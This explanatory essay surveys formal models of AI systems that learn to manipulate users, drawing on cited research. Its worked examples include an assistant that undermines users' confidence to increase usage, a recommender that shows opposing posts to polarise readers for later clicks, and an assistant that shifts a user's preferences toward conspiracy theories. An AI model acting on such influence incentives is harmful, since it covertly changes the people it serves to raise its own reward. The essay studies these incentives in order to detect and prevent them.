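# Formal models of AI systems that manipulate their users over time

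## How a decision model represents influence on a person

An AI system that interacts with the same person repeatedly can change that person. A recommender system, the software that picks posts or videos for a feed, affects what people watch and may affect what they like. A chatbot can change what its user believes or how often they ask it for help. Some products are designed to influence people, such as a program that teaches mathematics. Other influence looks more like manipulation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, multiple studies have found that products optimised for user engagement, including some AI companions, can foster psychological dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs.

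In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how an AI system could come to manipulate people without its designers intending it. They set aside cases where people use AI to manipulate others. A system trained to imitate human writing may copy the manipulation in that writing. A system trained to maximise clicks, watch time or approval may learn behaviour that changes the user, because that behaviour brings more reward. To study this second possibility, researchers need a model in which a person can change and an agent can gain from the change. They usually use a Markov decision process.

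### The Markov decision process

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a Markov decision process (MDP) as a model of an agent that takes the state of the world as input and responds with actions that affect that state. An MDP has four parts, $(S, A, T, R)$. An invented example is an assistant that helps one user write letters at work, with one exchange a day.

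- $S$ is the set of states. Here there are two: the user is self-reliant, or the user depends on the assistant.
- $A$ is the set of actions. The assistant can answer plainly, or it can make a remark that causes the user to doubt their own writing.
- $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A plain answer leaves the user as they were. A discouraging remark makes a self-reliant user dependent with probability 0.4. A dependent user stays dependent whatever the assistant does.
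- $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$. The operator scores usage, so a plain answer earns 1 point with a self-reliant user, who asks for little, and 3 points with a dependent user, who asks for a lot. A discouraging remark annoys the user and earns 0 that day.

The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. This is a strong assumption to make about a person, and modellers satisfy it by including more information in the state. If a user who has heard two discouraging remarks reacts differently from one who has heard none, the state has to include the number of remarks.

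A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. The agent's aim is a policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Over a horizon of $k$ steps that sum is $E[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t]$. For a run with no fixed end, the usual measure is $E[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. One can read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the run stops after any given step. To find the best policy, one works backwards from the end. With $t$ steps left, the value of a state is

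$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V_{t-1}(s') \Big],$$

that is, the reward now plus the average value of wherever the action leads. For the assistant facing a self-reliant user, with $\gamma = 1$, the two actions come out like this:

| Days left | Plain answer today | Discouraging remark today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 |
| 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6 |

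The assistant does best to answer plainly with one or two days left, and to make the discouraging remark with three. In the open-ended version, the remark is the better choice whenever $\gamma$ is above 5/9 (about 0.56).

The remark earns reward only through the change it makes in the user, and a longer horizon gives the agent more days to earn reward from that change. An objective has an influence incentive when changing the user raises the reward that the agent can get. This objective has one, although the operator only meant to count usage. Carroll and colleagues likewise argue that no recommender can addict a user in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps could attempt it gradually.

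The model represents the person through the user state, the part of $S$ that describes them. Here it is a single label, but in richer models it holds beliefs, preferences, mood and habits. The response model specifies how the person acts and how the user state changes after each action. In the example it amounts to one number, 0.4, and the recommendation to discourage depends on that number. If it were 0.2, the remark would still earn less than the alternative with three days left, 2.8 points compared with 3.

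### When the user's state is hidden

A real assistant cannot observe dependence and has to infer it from the user's words. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds to the model a set of possible observations $\Omega$ and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, which gives the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, illustrates the function with a sensor that is right 80% of the time, and the example here uses the same figure. Suppose the assistant observes only the user's first message each day. A dependent user asks for a finished letter 80% of the time and otherwise sends a draft to correct. For a self-reliant user, these probabilities are reversed.

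The agent now keeps a belief $b$, a probability for each state, and revises it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o) \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}.$$

The sum carries the old belief forward through the response model. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Say the assistant starts out certain that the user is self-reliant and makes a discouraging remark. The probability of dependence rises to 0.4. If the next message asks for a finished letter, the probability becomes 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 0.73. If the user sends a draft instead, it falls to 0.14. (The word "belief" does double duty in this literature. The user's beliefs are part of the state, while the agent's belief is its estimate of the state, which may include an estimate of what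 the user believes.)

This running estimate is all the memory the agent needs. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a correctly computed belief sums up the whole history, so no further record of past exchanges would improve the agent's decisions. Having no memory at all can make an agent perform much worse. Spaan describes a problem with two states that look alike, where a memoryless agent can at best break even by choosing at random, while an agent that remembers its last action does almost as well as one that sees everything. But wiping the letter assistant's memory would not necessarily make it harmless, because the rule "discourage anyone who brings a draft, answer everyone else plainly" needs no memory. Once the user has become dependent, this rule earns an average of 2.4 points a day, compared with 1 from a self-reliant user who gets only plain answers.

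Kaelbling and colleagues also stress that a POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since in general every action does both. For example, an assistant that asks "Are you happy with your own drafts?" learns something about the user and may also make the user doubt those drafts.

### The same mathematics describes help

These definitions also apply to problems other than manipulation. Steyvers and Mayer (2025) use a POMDP in *When not to help* to decide when an assistant should give advice or keep quiet. They worry about alert fatigue. For example, a driver whose car warns of a collision every time they pull into their garage may stop paying attention to warnings altogether.

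At each step of the model, the user makes a correct or incorrect decision on a familiar or unfamiliar task. Without advice, the user is always right on familiar tasks and right 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones. The assistant's advice is always correct, so a user who follows it is right. The user follows it with probability $\theta$, their current engagement with the assistant. The assistant observes the type of task and the outcome, but not $\theta$ or whether the user followed the advice.

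Engagement then changes at a rate $\eta$, set to 0.3. Advice that the user did not need lowers it to $\theta(1-\eta)$. Advice that prevents a mistake raises it to $\theta + (1-\theta)\eta$, and so does any mistake the user makes, whether they ignored advice or received none. A correct decision without advice leaves it unchanged. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an incorrect one, with no reward for engagement itself. Excessive advice reduces later reward when a user who has stopped listening gets a hard task wrong, so the model does not need an explicit penalty for it.

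Steyvers and Mayer approximated the best policy by searching forward from the current belief, and compared it with constant advice and no advice over 100 steps, with the type of task switching every 20 steps. Users made the correct decision 91% of the time under the planned policy, 85% with constant advice and 77% with no advice. The planned policy gave no advice on familiar tasks, which kept the user's attention for advice on unfamiliar ones. All three policies did better in this illustrative run than in the broader set of simulations, where the same default settings gave 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%, a gain of about three percentage points for the planned policy over constant advice. That advantage disappeared when users were right on only 70% or 80% of familiar tasks, where the best policy was to advise every time. All the users were simulated, and Steyvers and Mayer had not yet tested the response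 model on people. The model also relies on the demanding assumption that users can tell whether they would have been right without help.

Engagement here, like dependence in the letter assistant example, is a user state that the agent manages for the sake of later reward. If an operator rewarded engagement instead of correct decisions and left the rest of the model alone, the best policy would be never to help, because silence would never be worse than advice. A user who is about to make a mistake becomes more engaged with or without advice, and a user who is about to succeed loses engagement only if the agent gives advice. This result is partly an artefact of an update rule written for another purpose, since a real user would presumably forget an assistant that never spoke. Still, changing $R$ alone was enough to switch the agent from helping the user to letting the user fail.

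### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Even the helpful version has features that people associate with manipulation. The assistant gains by influencing the user's engagement, it plans to do so, and it may withhold advice for a reason the user does not know, although the user ends up making better decisions. Carroll and colleagues propose to consider such features separately, and characterise manipulation by incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

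Carroll and colleagues say that an incentive exists for a behaviour when it increases the reward the system receives in training. An analyst can look for one by using a causal influence diagram to check whether any path runs from the agent's actions through the user to the reward, or by solving a small model outright. The analysis has to cover the whole training setup, not only the objective, because a language model can pick up manipulation from its training text. Incentives are not strictly necessary for manipulation, since an untrained system with random settings could, by a remote chance, behave in a highly manipulative way. They are not sufficient either, because scarce data or short training can keep a system from ever acting on them. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, and developers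 can change incentives before anyone is harmed.

Intent is meant to pick out systems that reliably act on an incentive. A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which doesn't imply that it has a mind. Carroll and colleagues take one possible test from work by Zachary Kenton and others: change the effects of the system's actions and see whether its policy adapts. If the letter assistant's policy were recomputed with users who were immune to discouragement, the remarks would stop, which is good evidence that the assistant made them for their effect. This test is much harder to apply to a language model, because its model of the world is implicit and nobody agrees on how much planning is enough. A definition of manipulation that requires intent may therefore be impossible to apply, but without that requirement, a system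 would count as manipulative even if it took a harmful and covert action only once, while exploring at random.

Philosophers question whether manipulation requires intent even when the manipulator is human. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports Marcia Baron's argument that a manipulator need only aim to get the other person to do something, while being reckless about the means. The entry also considers an algorithm that tests versions of an interface and keeps whichever raises purchases. We would call the result manipulation if a person had deliberately chosen the same features. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation doesn't require intent, some that such systems manipulate only in a looser sense, and others attribute the manipulation to a designer who took too little care.

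Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware of this can be unreliable, because they can be wrong about how the system works and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Researchers can instead test how well users understand the system, for instance by checking whether they can predict its behaviour. In formal models, they can also measure how hard the system's conduct is to distinguish statistically from innocent conduct. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, and newer work often includes it in the definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) likewise contrasts covert optimisation for an undisclosed objective with open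 persuasion, though its taxonomy does not require every feature to be present.

The case against requiring manipulation to be covert is strong. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk discusses Anne Barnhill's example of a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. He does this openly, and she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Nagging and peer pressure are similar. Klenk adds that covertness is not sufficient for manipulation either, since a patient may not notice what a nurse does during an operation. A test for hidden influence alone would miss a chatbot that pleaded with its user every evening not to log off.

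Carroll and colleagues quote a definition from Jonathan Richens and others, on which an action harms a person if they would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this definition requires a baseline for comparison. The person's initial state is the simplest baseline but an inadequate one, because people change anyway and many changes are good. A news feed that informs its readers, for example, alters their beliefs. The alternative is the inaction baseline, an estimate of how the person would have developed had the system done nothing. For a recommender, however, "nothing" could mean random posts, posts in chronological order, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. The natural course of events is not neutral either, since some users would drift toward more polarised views by themselves.

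A definition that requires harm also excludes manipulation that benefits its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who manipulates a friend out of going back to an abusive partner. He may be right to do it, but it still seems he should have used some other means if he had one. Some researchers leave harm out and count all intentional influence as manipulative. That definition includes the mathematics tutor, which would be useless if it had no effect on what its students believe, and whose students may well have asked to be influenced.

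### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Covertness does most of the work in separating manipulation from its neighbours. On the account of Carroll and colleagues, a person who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, and one who knows and does not assent is being coerced. Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, turn a similar idea into formal logic. Write $E^d_i$ for "agent $i$ deliberately brings it about that", $K_j$ for "$j$ knows that" and $B_j$ for "$j$ believes that". Leaving out a clause that allows agent $i$ to have other aims at the same time, their definitions are:

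| Form of influence | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | $E^d_i\, B_j\varphi$ | $i$ gets $j$ to believe something |
| Deception (one form) | $E^d_i (B_j\varphi \wedge \neg K_j E^d_i B_j\varphi)$ | the same, and $i$ conceals having done it |
| Coercion | $E^d_i (E^d_j\varphi \wedge K_j E^d_i E^d_j\varphi)$ | $i$ gets $j$ to do something, and makes sure $j$ knows it |
| Manipulation (one form) | $E^d_i (E^d_j\varphi \wedge \neg K_j E^d_i E^d_j\varphi)$ | $i$ gets $j$ to do something, and makes sure $j$ does not know it |

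The formal definitions of coercion and this form of manipulation differ by one negation sign. A robber with a gun, for example, is using coercion and needs the victim to understand the situation and reason well about it.

The usual account of deception is narrower than the one in the table because it requires an intention to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, as does *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason. Manipulation can also work with truths, so a system that passes every test of factual accuracy may still manipulate. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a flight can tell you about real, recent plane crashes.

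If guilt trips count as manipulation, however, the negation sign no longer separates manipulation from coercion, and Klenk argues that something else must. He proposes that manipulation is careless influence, in which the influencer disregards whether the method reveals any reasons to the target. This definition fits reward-maximising systems rather well. The letter assistant's score contains no term for whether the user's writing is actually weak, so the assistant's remarks would be manipulative on Klenk's account even if it announced their purpose. This conclusion depends on treating a missing term in a reward function as disregard, which people who think manipulation requires a mind will reject.

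### Four questions to ask of any case

Researchers can examine a particular system without first settling these disputes, as long as they establish the facts that the competing definitions depend on. Answering four questions establishes most of these facts.

- What is rewarded?
- What does the agent know about the person?
- What does the person know about the agent?
- What counts as the comparison without influence?

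No separate question covers intent, because the evidence for it is how the policy changes when the reward or the agent's knowledge of the person changes.

For the letter assistant, the reward is usage, and the agent knows the response model and sees one message a day. The decision model does not include what the user knows about the agent, so as it stands it cannot be used to determine whether the influence is covert. The comparison is easy only because plain answers do not change the user in this simple example, so the user at the start and the user who received only plain answers are the same. Over a year of real letters, plain answers would also change the user, and the two would differ.

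## A news recommender rewarded for clicks

A news recommender can change what a reader will click on later just by choosing which posts to show. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates a person's opinions through its suggestions as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. They analyse systems that use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The problem looks harmless when written as an MDP, where the state is a record of recent posts and clicks, an action is the next post, and the reward is a click.

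This description leaves out the reader's interests. Suppose Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The recommender has identical records for the two, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics. A model that predicts clicks correctly therefore needs another variable, the user state $\theta$, which represents the interests that the record does not show and which the recommender cannot observe.

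### How a post leads to a later click

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows from causes to effects. Squares are the agent's decisions, circles are other facts about the world, and diamonds are rewards. The diagram that Kasirzadeh and Evans draw for the recommender repeats four nodes at every step $t$:

- $A_t$, a square, is the post that the recommender shows. A dashed arrow from $S_t$ to $A_t$ means that the recommender knows the record when it chooses.
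- $S_t$, a circle, is the record. Arrows run into $S_{t+1}$ from $S_t$, $A_t$ and $\theta_t$, because the new record depends on the old one, the post and the reader's interests.
- $\theta_t$, a circle, is the reader's interests. An arrow runs from $A_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, because what people read can change what interests them.
- $R_t$, a diamond, is the reward. Arrows run into it from $S_t$ and $S_{t+1}$, because comparing the two records shows whether the reader clicked.

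The designers want the path $A_t \to S_{t+1} \to R_t$, in which the recommender shows a post, the reader clicks and the click earns a reward. The arrow into $\theta$ creates another path, $A_t \to \theta_{t+1} \to S_{t+2} \to R_{t+1}$. For example, if the recommender shows a right-wing post ($A_t$) to a left-leaning reader who reacts against such posts, the reader becomes keener on left-wing ones ($\theta_{t+1}$). When the recommender then shows a left-wing post, the reader is more likely to click it, which adds a click to the record ($S_{t+2}$) and earns a reward ($R_{t+1}$).

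An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if controlling $X$ is a means of getting reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define this exactly for diagrams with a single decision $D$, which can be the choice of a whole policy. Let $U$ be the total reward. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the reward if $X$ took the value it would have under decision $d$, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

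$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa^D],$$

where $pa^D$ is what the agent observes before deciding.

Suppose, for example, that a reader clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on right-wing posts with probability 0.1, and that seeing a right-wing post raises the first probability to 0.44. The recommender chooses today's post, and tomorrow's will be left-wing. A left-wing post today leads to 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 expected clicks over the two days. A right-wing post leads to 0.1 + 0.44 = 0.54, so the best policy is to show the left-wing post. But if the recommender could keep today's 0.4 and also give the reader the interests a right-wing post would produce, it would get 0.4 + 0.44 = 0.84. This differs from 0.8, so the incentive exists, although acting on it here would lose more clicks than it gains. If eight or more left-wing posts followed, the extra 0.04 expected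 clicks per post would outweigh the 0.3 lost today.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a reward. The reader's interests lie on such a path. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if the recommender can raise its expected reward by influencing $\theta$. They say the recommender "exploits" tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where posts had no effect on later preferences.

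Researchers had already proposed fixes for reward tampering, in which an agent alters the function that scores it. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these fixes do not work for the recommender, because its scoring rule stays the same and the reader changes. Several of them work only if the hidden variable leaves no trace in the next state. A record of clicks is such a trace, and the recommender needs one to learn what its readers like. Other researchers have proposed penalising the agent for shifting readers' preferences, or using path-specific objectives, which exclude the path through $\theta$ from what the agent optimises.

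### A recommender that polarises its readers

To see whether a learner would exploit tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows one reader 30 posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated readers start with these probabilities of clicking:

| Reader | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
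| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Whenever a left-wing reader sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the probability cannot exceed 0.75. The same happens in reverse for right-wing readers, while centrists do not change. This model simplifies findings that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The recommender observes only how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of those the reader clicked. Each click earns 1 point, and the discount factor is 0.999, so late clicks count almost as much as early ones.

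The recommender learned by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the total future reward from each action in each state. Kasirzadeh and Evans ran 10,000 test episodes with each reader. With left-wing readers, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the episode on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what kind of reader it had. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these earned few clicks. For the remaining half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which the reader was by then more likely to click on. With right-wing readers it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. Centrists got posts that suited their initial tastes, which is good evidence that the recommender showed the others opposing posts for their effect on the reader. The same three phases appeared with readers that were not used in training.

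The possible gain can be calculated for a known reader. If the factor were always 1.1, seven right-wing posts would bring the strong-left reader to the ceiling. Showing those seven and then 23 left-wing posts would earn about 18 clicks, compared with 12 from showing 30 left-wing posts to the same reader if the reader never changed.

However, a crude policy got about as much reward in the simulation as the learned one. It chose posts at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because retraining kept producing the tampering policy even though others did about as well. The crude policy also polarised its readers, by accident, because ten random posts include about three from the opposing side. It does not count as exploiting tampering, because it would follow the same rule if readers never changed.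 Their definition therefore concerns why a recommender acts as it does, and the effect on readers would need a separate measure. As with the letter assistant, one cannot tell from the model whether the influence is covert.

### Whether a learner acts on the incentive

Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy. Commercial recommenders that use reinforcement learning mostly rely on deep Q-learning, which has no such guarantee and might settle on a good policy that doesn't involve tampering with users.

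*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) had already studied how the training procedure affects this. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender can cause it by changing what its users like, or by changing who its users are, for instance by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. The shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning makes collisions rarer and so makes its own predictions false.

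Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is "present" if a behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the learner would tend to learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the learner actually does it. They built very simple tests to find out which procedures reveal an incentive. In one of these, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

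| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. The designers set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should maximize only its immediate reward and defect. Cooperating is a failure here because the agent gives up immediate reward to change its future situation, much as the recommender did with its unpopular posts.

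Ordinary learners almost always passed the first test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this change, learners often failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner was as short-sighted as before, but selection favored those that had been cooperating, because they were receiving the benefits when it took place. A second test, on a prediction task where a deliberately bad guess made the next round easier, gave similar results.

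Q-learning without selection also failed in 10 of 30 runs. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, or defects after defecting, for a reward of −1/2, so cooperating can look as good as defecting. The failure occurred only with a particular starting point, which included an artificial memory. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect.

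Context swapping moves learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefits from each investment. It brought failures close to the level of ordinary training, but it did not help in a toy news recommender. In that model, showing readers an article always raised their interest in its topic, and they returned more often if they liked what they saw. The recommender changed its readers even under ordinary training, but population-based training made their interests drift faster and further. Among learners that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy, population-based training also changed readers more at the same accuracy.

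As a remedy, Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest combining several models and keeping reinforcement learning out of the one that represents user engagement. The results above suggest that an outer loop of selection could bring the incentive back. Carroll and colleagues suggest that companies may already run such a loop, since retraining and retuning a short-term system to raise profits could favour versions that influence users over the long term.

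### What a diagram can establish

One objection to this kind of analysis is that a system may have an incentive without acting on it. Everitt and colleagues accept that their method cannot compare the strength of incentives. A path in the diagram means only that some set of probabilities would create an incentive, and if posts had no effect on this reader, there would be no incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes such incentives from intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy. The recommender with two posts to show had an incentive to polarise its reader, but it showed the left-wing post to get today's click. The same graphical criteria apply to incentives and intentions, so telling them apart requires evidence about the policy, such as the simulation's results for centrists.

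The diagram is more informative when no path runs from the recommender's decision through the reader's interests to the reward. The recommender then has no incentive to change those interests, whatever the probabilities are, and a designer can check this before training anything. The recommender might still change its readers' interests as a side effect, but doing so would not increase its reward.

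Another objection is that the choice of nodes is contestable. Carroll and colleagues point out that preferences and beliefs have no clean boundary, and that an AI system may represent the world in quite different terms from ours. A diagram that leaves out $\theta$ doesn't show the incentive. I think this objection casts less doubt on whether the path exists than on how to interpret it.

The example of Alice and Bob shows that a diagram without $\theta$ predicts clicks incorrectly, and dividing $\theta$ into beliefs and interests would reroute the path, not remove it. Whether a post changes later clicks is also a factual question, whatever terms the system uses internally. The labels on the paths are harder to defend, because Kasirzadeh and Evans treat every path through the reader's interests as undesirable. A recommender that got clicks by using good reporting to interest someone in local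 politics would therefore count as tampering too.

### Evidence from real feeds

These models date from 2020 and 2021 and involve no real users. Researchers have since audited working feeds. Many of these feeds rank each post by the predicted response to it, without planning a sequence of posts. Ward, Everitt and colleagues argue that there is an incentive to influence the user even without such planning, because people read a post before deciding whether to like it, although the effect is stronger over longer interactions.

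*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 users with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Users felt worse about that side after reading them, and did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, but may have favoured posts they already agreed with. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports a later study of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter), which found that posts at odds with a user's stated values were more likely to be amplified.

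Such audits show what a feed selects, but testing whether the selection changes people requires an experiment. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used an imitation of YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania, so there was little time for gradual influence.

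Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a longer experiment, in which William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Compared with a chronological feed, ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. Tampering requires a change in users that raises engagement, and this change in perception did not clearly do so.

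*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of lasting change. The study randomly assigned 4,965 users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. It did not affect partisanship or hostility between the parties. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect on their views.

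This asymmetry shows that the measured effect depends heavily on the comparison without influence. A study that only switched the algorithm off would have found no political effect, as an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram did. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they continued to see in the chronological feed. This explanation resembles the path through $\theta$. The two groups may also have differed in ways that the researchers did not measure, since people had chosen their original feeds.

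None of these studies shows that a recommender selected posts because of how they would change the reader. To test for that, researchers would have to retrain the recommender as though posts had no effect on later preferences, then compare its choices with the original's. Carroll and colleagues note that outsiders rarely get the necessary access, and that Twitter withheld its model's weights when it published parts of its algorithm. They also report that several platforms seemed to be considering reinforcement learning on long-term metrics, partly to reduce clickbait. That would give their recommenders more opportunity to influence users slowly, which is the hardest kind of influence to detect.

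## An assistant that can change what its user wants

The letter assistant and the news recommender earned reward from usage and clicks, which are poor stand-ins for what people want. Rewarding an assistant for satisfying its user's real preferences also has a problem, because preferences change and the assistant can help to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard that instruction and order fast food.

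Whatever the assistant does now goes against something Alice asked for. It could also remove the conflict by changing what she wants. If training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up content with her diet, although she would have been horrified by that outcome when she made the resolution.

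### A reward function for each state of mind

Carroll and colleagues model such cases with a Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), which has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle.$$

- $S$ is the set of states of the world outside the user's head.
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the user can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how the user evaluates the assistant's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
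- $A$ is the set of actions.
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability of the next state of the world together with the next cognitive state, so it contains the response model.
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is a family of reward functions, one for each $\theta$.

Each reward function scores every possible event, including events that happen while the user is in a different state of mind. When Alice makes her resolution, for example, she already has a view about what the assistant should do on the day she wants fast food.

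The letter assistant's MDP did not represent such views. Its state included the user's dependence, and it scored each day by the user's condition that day. Treating satisfaction the same way would mean scoring each day only by Alice's opinion that day, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this is already a decision about whose opinion counts. Any other decision can also be written as an ordinary MDP, by keeping the whole history in the state and giving a total reward at the end, but someone has to make that decision before the MDP can be written.

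In practice, $R_\theta$ is whatever a good reward-learning method would return if applied to the person while they were in state $\theta$. Existing methods do not separate preferences from hunger, mood or error. For example, a method that assumes people act rationally might infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could recover a single underlying "true" reward function, because that would require either a correct model of human error or a person who gives fully informed and unbiased feedback.

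A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it maximises $E_\pi[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})]$, the expected total reward over $H$ steps when every step is evaluated with the reward function the user has in state of mind $\theta$. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every $\theta$ that the user could reach. If a policy is optimal with respect to all of them, it is the natural choice. Otherwise, someone has to choose which reward functions to satisfy.

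### When influencing Bob starts to pay

In the example that Carroll and colleagues call "Conspiracy Influence", an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob's scores are:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

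Natural Bob never wants to see this material and influenced Bob always does, whether or not he would believe it at the time. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the assistant maximises real-time reward, in which Bob scores each step according to his state of mind when the step begins. He starts out natural. Plans that mix the two actions never come out best at the horizons below, which leaves two to compare:

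| Horizon | Do nothing throughout | Influence throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

Influencing Bob scores higher than doing nothing once the horizon reaches three steps, because the first step loses 110 points relative to doing nothing and each later step gains 90. Natural Bob's objection counts only in the first step, because after that Bob has changed and no longer objects. A short horizon protects him only if he has not yet changed. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the run begins, the assistant keeps showing them to him even with a horizon of one, because doing so scores 100 points and stopping scores −100.

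Perhaps Bob's scores are too mild, and someone who dreaded this outcome would score it lower. To stop an assistant with a horizon of 10, natural Bob would have to score the influence below −800, and each step added to the horizon would lower that threshold by another 90. Influenced Bob could respond by raising his own scores. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and note that the scores would never settle.

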